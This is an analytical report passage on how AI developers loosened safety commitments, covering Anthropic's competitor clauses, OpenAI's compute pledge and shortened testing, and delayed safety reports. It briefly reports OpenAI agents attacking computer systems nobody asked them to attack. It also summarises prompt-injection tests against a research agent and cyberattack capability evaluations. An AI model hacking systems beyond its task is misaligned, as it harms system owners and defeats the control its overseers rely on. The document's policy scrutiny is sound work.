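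The remaining commitments about competitors are in Appendix A. The first two apply only to a "highly capable" model, which in version 3.0 meant one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into a single year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
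| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards | No commitment to delay |

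The last row is not in Appendix A but follows from the other three. It describes the situation that worries Anthropic most. One careless or secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment, since Anthropic needs strong evidence about all of them. The first commitment can also expire. If Anthropic were six months ahead but needed nine months to make a model safe, it could wait until a rival drew near and then resume.

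### What Anthropic added in exchange

Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report goes further than a system card by covering every publicly released model, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks, and by assessing the overall danger and whether the benefits justify it. The policy also sets conditions on using the argument that a model adds little to existing risk. If Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole is creating high risk and relies partly on that argument to go ahead, it must describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, whereas ordinarily the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

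Anthropic's new policy is stricter than OpenAI's on this point, because OpenAI has no similar rule for the comparison it makes under section 4.2.

Anthropic's second addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. One goal is to find more weaknesses in its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme find together. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but achievable, and says they are "not hard commitments". It will report whether it meets them, and will try not to lower goals merely because it missed them.

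An outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. When Anthropic published version 3.0, none of its models counted as highly capable. Williams and Freund observed that until one did, the company would effectively be "grading its own homework".

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In version 3.1, released in April 2026, it responded to the impression that it would pause only if Appendix A applied, adding that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in other cases too. Anthropic described the change as mostly a clarification. The change restores the possibility of a pause but does not restore the obligation to pause. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review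 and to approve or reject the reviewers, which strengthens oversight. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

In version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, Anthropic again revised the definition of a highly capable model. A model now qualifies if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. The second test is not met if progress is steady only because AI tools are making up for a slowdown elsewhere. The two commitments to delay and the automatic outside review depend on this definition. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". It also changed who must receive completely unredacted Risk Reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.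 The three scenarios and the commitments attached to them stayed the same.

### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's central argument is that a pause that made its own models safer could leave the world less safe, because the danger depends on every developer, not only the most careful one. If one company paused to build safeguards and the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company that paused would fall behind and lose its ability to do research on the most advanced models and to influence policy. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, and it kept that sentence in July 2026.

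Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, now expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot show that it is high either. METR's escape clause had assumed that a company would one day be able to announce that AI had become dangerous, and that governments would react. Anthropic was already in the grey zone in May 2025, when it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that a model would help with weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that if one company paused alone in such a period, most people would see it as a false alarm.

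Karnofsky also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which a believable promise from one company to hold back can persuade the other to do the same. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity. If a rival gains more from racing than from joint restraint, a promise from Anthropic to hold back would not persuade it.

Karnofsky's most concrete complaint is about how the old rules affected staff inside Anthropic. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The old policy implied that Anthropic would then have to protect its weights against theft by states, which Karnofsky thought it could not do in time without stopping or nearly stopping AI development, perhaps for years. Anthropic pointed out that RAND considers its highest security level, SL5, "currently not possible".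 Staff therefore knew that finding that a model had crossed a threshold could badly damage the company. Karnofsky does not think they made unreasonable judgements, but he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were not that capable, so on this view the very strict promise made the tests less trustworthy.

The argument about pressure on the tests is persuasive, and it comes from someone who saw it happen. It supports replacing requirements that can't be met, but not necessarily with non-binding goals. The claim that a lone pause makes the world *less* safe needs more support than the claim that it achieves little. In Gan's model, one company's restraint has little effect but does no harm. Anthropic's stronger conclusion holds only if its presence at the frontier reduces the danger by more than its models add to it. That may be true, but outsiders can't easily check it,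 and any leading developer could say the same about itself.

Karnofsky describes the revision as "learning from design flaws" and says that the poor prospects for regulation were not recent news. He had been pushing for the change for about a year. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, four months before a spokesperson told Obsolete that the company could not simply rewrite its policy at any time. The early discussions make it less likely that a single model or rival prompted the change. They also suggest that some people at Anthropic doubted the pause commitment while the public still had reason to rely on it.

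### Had Anthropic ever promised to pause?

News reports treated version 3.0 as a broken promise. According to TIME, the old policy had "categorically barred" Anthropic from training models above a certain level without adequate safeguards. The policy's main text supported this reading, but the 2023 and 2024 versions included exceptions, so the bar was never categorical. The Wall Street Journal wrote that Anthropic "Dials Back AI Safety Commitments" because of competitive pressure, which matches the documents more closely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making a U-turn and said that unilateral commitments had made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

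Mowshowitz gathers evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that employees had presented the policy as binding. One employee, Evan Hubinger, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would one day force a pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He set up a prediction market on whether it would force a pause, and by April 2026 the probability was near zero.

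Karnofsky accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging that readers could easily take the policy as a commitment to pause unilaterally and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Thomas said that he and other employees had shown poor judgement in how they talked about the commitments. Mowshowitz argues that people chose to work for Anthropic, or to support it, partly because of that impression, so the company gained from a promise it later withdrew. Even so, he would not have wanted Anthropic to keep the old rule whatever the consequences, and he thought it much better to admit the change in advance than to break the promise quietly later.

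Mowshowitz objects more strongly to the new standard. The 2024 footnote applied if another developer had reached a threshold, or was about to, without proper safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may be the first to reach the threshold. Mowshowitz summarised the company's position as "as responsible as the least responsible major rival", and replied that "reality does not grade on a curve". His summary is too harsh for the policy as a whole, because Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever anyone else does, and he expects it to do better than its worst rival. But it fairly describes the commitments to delay, because in a close race, whether Anthropic has to delay at all depends on what its least careful competitor does.

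Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but came to view it more positively. They point out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. They compare three courses open to it when it could not make a model safe enough. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its added risk was small even when it was not. The third course, which they prefer, was to drop the promise openly and publish more.

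They still list serious drawbacks. A pause would have shown the world, at great expense to Anthropic, that the company considered the danger real. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk and then defends a release would not have the same effect. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They argue that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for strong regulation, and could meanwhile make more promises that do not depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They are less troubled by the loss of the pause commitment itself, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

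This is the safety framework revision most directly linked to competition, because Anthropic gives competition as its main reason. Anthropic changed the rule before the higher thresholds applied, and may have spared itself a delay of years. It disclosed the change fully and tightened its reporting, but these steps don't replace the lost protection. Under the old rule, subject to the footnote, Anthropic would have had to delay a model it could not make safe, and now it might not. Karnofsky's account of unworkable requirements explains why Anthropic needed a different rule, but the new rule binds Anthropic less because of the race that the company itself describes.

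No company appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. Karnofsky considered waiting until Anthropic had to use its footnote but decided against it, because he feared other developers would conclude that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient and nobody would react. OpenAI would have to announce any use of section 4.3, so its silence suggests that it has not used the clause. That silence does not show whether OpenAI has made the private comparisons with rivals that section 4.2 allows.

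### Promising together

If one company can't hold back alone, the obvious remedy is for all of them to make the same promise. Seven months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, its chief executive called for a general slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He did so because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

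Amodei's plan follows the logic of version 3.0. The only step Anthropic would take alone is to give outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access so they can check whether it follows its safety practices. Limits on the speed of progress would require an agreement among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt to reach one with authoritarian governments. Amodei warned that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support.

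Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. If they meant it, this is evidence against Karnofsky's view that rivals, at least the leading ones, would exploit restraint. But an endorsement requires no sacrifice, and none of them had yet given up a release. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

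The first joint promise came on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. President Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that he uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the agreement's four points. The companies will maintain internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They will give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outside parties will assess the companies, and an independent committee of each board will review progress reports on the controls.

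Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it was a start and not the only thing the companies would do. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the agreement as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. But Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the danger.

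The accord addresses part of the problem Anthropic described. Companies need to know what their rivals are doing before they can rely on one another, and they could learn this from good audits. Such audits might also provide the "strong evidence" about competitors that would trigger Anthropic's second commitment to delay. But none of the four points, as Duball reports them, requires a company to slow down or hold back a dangerous model. The accord also leaves out every Chinese developer, while Anthropic's commitment depends on all competitors with highly capable models.

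By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for it and listed what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily towards them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic had already written in version 3.0 that its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and judged their safety arguments. A law could impose such oversight on the companies it covers, including those that had made no voluntary commitments.

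## Less testing time and fewer resources than promised

A company can also weaken a promise without changing its wording, by giving the promised work less time or computing power. Outsiders seldom see this because budgets and testing schedules are internal. Three such cases at OpenAI became public mainly because current and former staff, most of them speaking anonymously, talked to reporters.

### The 20% pledge

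On 5 July 2023, sixteen days before the White House commitments, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team with four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Compute means computing power, which AI companies get mostly from specialised chips and rarely have enough of. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying that 20% "is not a small amount".

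The pledge was less definite than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of whatever it bought later. If OpenAI had 100 units then and its total later grew to 500, the promised 20 units would be only 4% of the total. OpenAI said it would provide the compute over the four years to July 2027, but published no schedule.

OpenAI also didn't make clear who would get the compute. The opening lines of its announcement link the compute to the new team. In a later passage, OpenAI dedicates the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", calls the team its "chief basic research bet" and says it expects many other teams to contribute.

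Kahn (21 May 2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to 20%. Six anonymous people familiar with the team's work told him that it got far less in OpenAI's quarterly budgets, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. One source said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year.

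A later New Yorker investigation, which Tech Brew summarised in April 2026, put the team's share at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. If that is a share of the July 2023 total, OpenAI would have provided about 4% during the team's ten months had it spread the compute evenly. The reported amount fits only a schedule that left most of the compute until later, and OpenAI closed the team long before then.

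Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes Leike's public explanation that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. The company described this as moving them into its wider research organisation instead of keeping them, in Holmes's word, "cloistered" (*Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*). Holmes nonetheless thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

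In July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its compute was going to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise to devote 20% of its compute to safety-related research over several years (NDTV, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the promise covered "safety efforts across the entire company", and Kwon told the senators that OpenAI had always intended it to. Kwon did not say how much compute the company had used for this research so far.

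OpenAI did expect many teams to contribute when it announced the commitment in 2023, which partly supports Kwon. But it tied the compute to one problem, controlling superintelligent AI, and described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safe. Under the 2024 wording, OpenAI could also count those existing efforts, such as training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, which makes 20% much easier to reach.

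OpenAI effectively abandoned the pledge in 2024, when it closed the team it had called its chief bet, having given that team too few chips. It may not have broken the pledge's literal terms, which give it until July 2027. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former team member, has said publicly that the pledge helped recruit many people and that OpenAI broke it.

The cause is less clear. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to get it chips. On this account, internal politics caused much of the shortage. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Leike blamed OpenAI's focus on products, which is closer to the explanation that AI companies were racing each other,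 but none of Kahn's sources linked a refused request for chips to competition with a particular rival.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the same week that Sutskever and Leike left. The launch was the company's first major chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, then five months old. Two months later, the Washington Post published an account of the testing.

Three anonymous people told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. Testers compressed the tests into one week despite employees' complaints. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

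A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the tests had taken a single week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but called the timing "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. She said the company had run extensive internal and external tests, had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future. The one-week period is therefore well established, but the reports of complaints and pressure come from anonymous sources.

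The representative also said that in the weeks before the launch, the team rehearsed the tests and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He said that in April he had agreed with senior leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

Under the plan, a bad result could still change what OpenAI released. The plan also makes the party look less damning, since OpenAI expected to launch some version of GPT-4o whatever the tests found. But a fallback helps only if testers find the problem in time, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. A week may be enough to catch obvious dangers, but not those that experts find only after working with a model for a long time.

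Neither the White House commitments nor OpenAI's own framework set a minimum testing time, so the company did not break an explicit promise here. Employees had still expected more from a process the company had presented as rigorous. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned that February, three months before GPT-4o came out, said in a podcast interview that he had seen a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. The problem he described was therefore older than the GPT-4o launch.

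### From months to days

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 received six months of testing, but o3, which OpenAI was about to release, received only days. Some testers had less than a week. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, one of them called this "reckless" and said OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

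The comparison probably makes the recent change look larger than it was. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, before OpenAI had made any of these promises and when its staff presumably had to invent many of the tests. GPT-4o got a week of testing in 2024. If both newspapers are right, most of the reduction had happened a year before o3. Their reports also suggest that o3's testers benefited little from Held's promise of more time.

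Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes an on-the-record statement from METR, one of OpenAI's outside testers, that it evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple supporting software. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. A correction to the original TechCrunch story, carried by All Global News, says METR did not mean that it had less time than for o1, the previous model. METR's statement therefore supports the claim that testing time was short, but not that it had decreased.

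The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had tested specially fine-tuned versions only of older, less capable models. Of the reported cuts in testing, this one conflicts most clearly with a written commitment, because OpenAI had promised such tests in its 2023 framework, which remained in force until four days after the article. The Decoder noted that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model from early 2025, includes a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. The missing result is consistent with what the newspaper's sources said and with Stein-Perlman's view that OpenAI had ignored this promise, though it does not prove that nobody ran the test.

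A former technical employee told the newspaper that it was bad practice to test a checkpoint, a version of a model saved before its development is finished, and then release a later version. Further training might add a dangerous ability that nobody had tested for. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. In its system card for o3-mini, OpenAI lists a "near-final checkpoint" among the versions it tested and warns that results for the model in use may vary.

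Testing checkpoints can also improve safety, because testers can start before a model is finished. OpenAI later gave outside laboratories early checkpoints of GPT-5. Checkpoint testing becomes dangerous when nobody repeats the most important tests on the final version.

### Can automated tests make up for lost time?

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said more efficient, automated tests had shortened the schedules, and it wrote those tests into its framework a few days later.

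Automation is a reasonable explanation for some of the reduction in testing time. A computer can put ten thousand biology questions to a model and mark the answers overnight, where human graders would need weeks. It can also repeat the test on every new version. Automation helps much less when people have to do the work. A trial of whether novices perform better in a laboratory with a model's help takes as long as the laboratory work. An expert may need days to think of a jailbreak that no automated test includes.

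OpenAI could support its case by running both the old tests and the faster ones on the same model and publishing whether the faster ones found the same dangers. It could report how many hours experts spent on each model, which would show whether it had shortened testing by doing less work or by using more people and computers at once. Where it had tested an earlier checkpoint, it could repeat a sample of the tests on the released version and publish the differences. Serious problems that users discovered soon after release would weaken its case. Heidecke's defence, as The Decoder reports it, includes none of this evidence.

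OpenAI ran slower tests for one later model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, it fine-tuned the model to test whether an attacker could push it past the framework's danger thresholds. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI set the review's narrow scope and had the right to approve what METR published about it. This shows that OpenAI could run such tests in 2025, but not that it ran them for the models it kept on its own servers.

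### Launch dates and rivals

The table applies the six tests to the three cases and notes which answers depend on anonymous sources.

| | 20% pledge | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than promised? | Yes for the team (mostly anonymous), unknown for OpenAI as a whole | No minimum time promised | Yes on fine-tuned tests (mostly anonymous), no minimum time promised |
| Timing | Throughout the team's ten months | First major use of the framework | Days before release |
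| OpenAI's stated reason | The pledge covered the whole company | One week was enough | Automated tests are faster |
| Disclosed by OpenAI? | No | Only after reporters asked | Use of checkpoints, but not the shorter schedule |
| Anything in exchange? | Nothing known | Fallback version, promise of more time | Automated tests |
| Likely saving | Scarce chips | Perhaps several weeks | Perhaps several weeks |

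The savings were large enough to matter in a race, but that does not show that a rival caused the cuts. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google opened its annual developer conference, but such coincidences are common. If OpenAI's rivals together hold 30 notable launches or events a year, a date picked at random has roughly a one-in-five chance of falling within a day of one. Still, Google's conference is bigger than most such events and its date was public well in advance, so OpenAI could easily have chosen its launch date with the conference in mind. The Post's account does not mention the conference.

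If OpenAI chose the GPT-4o launch date to upstage Google, that alone would show only that it was competing for attention. Blaming the race for weaker testing also requires evidence that OpenAI set the date before it knew how long the tests would take, that the testers needed more time, and that OpenAI refused to wait. There is good evidence that OpenAI set the date first and kept to it, but whether the testers needed more time is disputed. The case is therefore fairly strong evidence that a deadline squeezed safety work, and weaker evidence that a rival prompted the deadline.

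For o3, the link to competition is more direct but relies on anonymous sources. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. These sources were in a position to know about the schedule, but the testers among them may not have known why executives chose it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, during a "code red", an internal push to improve ChatGPT amid concern that Google was pulling ahead. An OpenAI executive told Fortune (2025) that the code red had helped with the release but was not why the model came out that week, since the company had been building it for many months. Nothing in her account suggests that OpenAI shortened the safety tests.

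OpenAI has also slowed down when a rival did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company paused some work on its Astra model in August 2026 because of potentially critical cyber risks, days after Anthropic insisted it had no need to slow down. OpenAI's rule for Critical models called for such a halt, but no comparable rule entitled the people testing GPT-4o and o3 to more time.

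## Releasing models before, or without, their safety reports

Anyone can see whether a company published a safety report, though outsiders seldom learn how long it tested a model. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI released important models without safety reports. Most of the reports appeared weeks later, but OpenAI decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1.

| Release | Public access | Report | Delay |
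|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025, for $200-a-month subscribers | 25 February | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short card on 16 April, detailed results on 28 April | 22 and 34 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | No report planned |
| xAI's Grok 4 | By 10 July 2025 | Card dated 20 August | About six weeks |
| Google's upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think | 12 February 2026, mainly for subscribers | Card for Gemini 3.1 Pro | About a week, if the model was the same |

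None of the companies' promises set a date for a report, so a company could publish late without clearly breaking any of them. Besides the White House and Seoul commitments, Google had accepted a G7 code of conduct in October 2023, under which companies publicly report what their advanced systems can do and how people should use them.

The wording still suggests that reports should be prompt. Under the White House text, companies should report the results of adversarial tests "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment" (quoted in Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Such tests have to finish before release, and a company that already has the results has little reason to withhold all of them for weeks. The companies could have written "within two months of release" if they had meant that. The text also covers "public releases" with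 no exception for previews or products limited to paying customers.

### Deep research: a card for the cheaper subscription

OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). It ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI did not release separately until April. At first only Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, could use it. OpenAI published the system card on 25 February, the same day it began extending the tool to Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month (Willison, 2025).

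OpenAI had planned this timing. According to *We're in Deep Research* (Mowshowitz, 2025), the company tested models before even a limited release, but thought it had to publish the results only when a model reached Plus users, free users or API customers. It told Mowshowitz that it had rated this version of o3 as medium risk and would publish the system card when Plus users got access, which it did.

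Mowshowitz thought the delay went strongly against the spirit of the White House and Seoul commitments. Anyone willing to pay $200 could use deep research, so the price would not have stopped a determined attacker. Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, supported releasing models in stages but did not think a high price excused publishing nothing about the red-teaming. OpenAI also could not easily claim that deep research was just a product built on an already documented model, because it used a version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released, with further training to browse the web.

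OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says the company ran its safety tests before the Pro launch, then used the time before the wider release for more human and automated testing of some risks. The card contains information that early users might have wanted. One outside tester used the tool to find the communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. OpenAI also tested whether malicious instructions on a web page could take control of the tool. In the worst case, such attacks worked 18.5% of the time before OpenAI added safeguards and 2.6% afterwards. The staged release had the benefit of limiting how many people used the tool while OpenAI was still testing it, but OpenAI could have staged the release and still published its first results on 2 February.

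### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, anyone could use the model for free from that day. Within days, Google had rolled it out to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

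On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was experimental. According to TIME's summary of her explanation, Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them, then publishes a model card at the full launch. She said Google had already run safety tests.

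Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April. It had only a brief section on safety and did not mention outside testers. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the card "meager" and part of a race to the bottom. Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April it added 17 pages of detailed results, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them. A longer technical report followed in late June, about three months after the model's release.

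Calling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" or a "preview" does not justify the delay in publishing its safety report. Google had given the model to all its free users, which is hardly a limited release. According to a footnote in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, the model first documented as a "preview" was the same one that Google had released as "experimental" in March. Other previews had safety reports. For example, OpenAI called GPT-4.5 a "research preview" in February 2025 and still described its safety tests in the *GPT-4.5 System Card*.

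### Had Google finished its tests?

Bankston suggested two explanations for the late model card. Google might not have finished testing before the release, or it might have adopted a policy of holding back results until a model's full launch. If testing was unfinished, Google may have broken its Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment, but if it was holding back results, it was only slow to publish.

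Google's card lends some support to the first explanation. Google's framework sets capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, and an alert threshold well below each one. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that models it builds before the next round of tests will stay below the critical level. Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 therefore gave it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level.

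Google's tests found that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks. On a new set of hacking tasks, the model solved 11 of the 28 at medium difficulty and 4 of the 12 at the level of an experienced professional. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but that a version released within months might. It began testing more often and sped up work on its safeguards. The prediction from Gemini 2.0 was correct. The public learned about the alert only after the model had been in public use for 34 days.

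The card does not give the dates of these tests. Google told Fortune that "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" had come before the release, but the card lists both separately from the dangerous-capability tests under Google's safety framework. Doshi did not make clear which safety tests she meant. So Google may have had all the results on 25 March, or it may have relied on the previous model's results and tested the new one later.

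Google was faster with the next version, dated 6 May, and updated the card within three days. It repeated some of the cyber tests and relied on the March model's results for the other dangers. It also said it would publish a detailed technical report only once per model family. Bankston worried that this would leave out versions fine-tuned for work such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

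### The lawmakers' letter

On 29 August 2025, in a letter organised by PauseAI UK, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 signatories, including the former defence secretary Lord Browne. The signatories asked the company to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timetable for future safety reports, and say for each release which governments and outside groups had tested the model and when.

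Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, "including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments". It told TIME that the model's outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Google described outside checks, including the institute's, as part of its development process, but the institute received the model only after 25 March, too late for its findings to affect the decision to release it.

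PauseAI thinks Google's late model card broke the spirit of the promise to assess risks before deployment, while its silence about government testers broke the letter of paragraph VIII, in which companies promise to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risk. Google did not answer when Fortune asked about this in April, and TIME published the answer 157 days after the model's release. Google could reply that paragraph VIII sets no deadline either, but it explained little during the five months it declined to answer.

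The complaint about the institute's late access has less support in the Seoul text, under which companies should consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The letter also gives the wait for the first card as a month, but it was 22 days. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said the group was concerned about other companies too and had chosen Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

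### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. For example, in the scores Google collected for its own model card, GPT-4.1 scored 66.3% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, while o3 scored 83.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, GPT-4.1 scored 5.4% and o3 scored 20.3%.

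Whether this excused OpenAI depends on what the "current" frontier means in the White House text, which is unsettled. The more natural reading is the frontier of July 2023, in which case GPT-4.1 almost certainly required a report, since OpenAI advertised it as more capable than even GPT-4o. No report was required if the term means the frontier on the day of release. The Seoul definition covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so it also seems to exclude GPT-4.1. OpenAI's position is therefore defensible, but it relies on the less demanding reading of the White House text. Under that reading, each new top model also makes it easier to exempt the next model below it.

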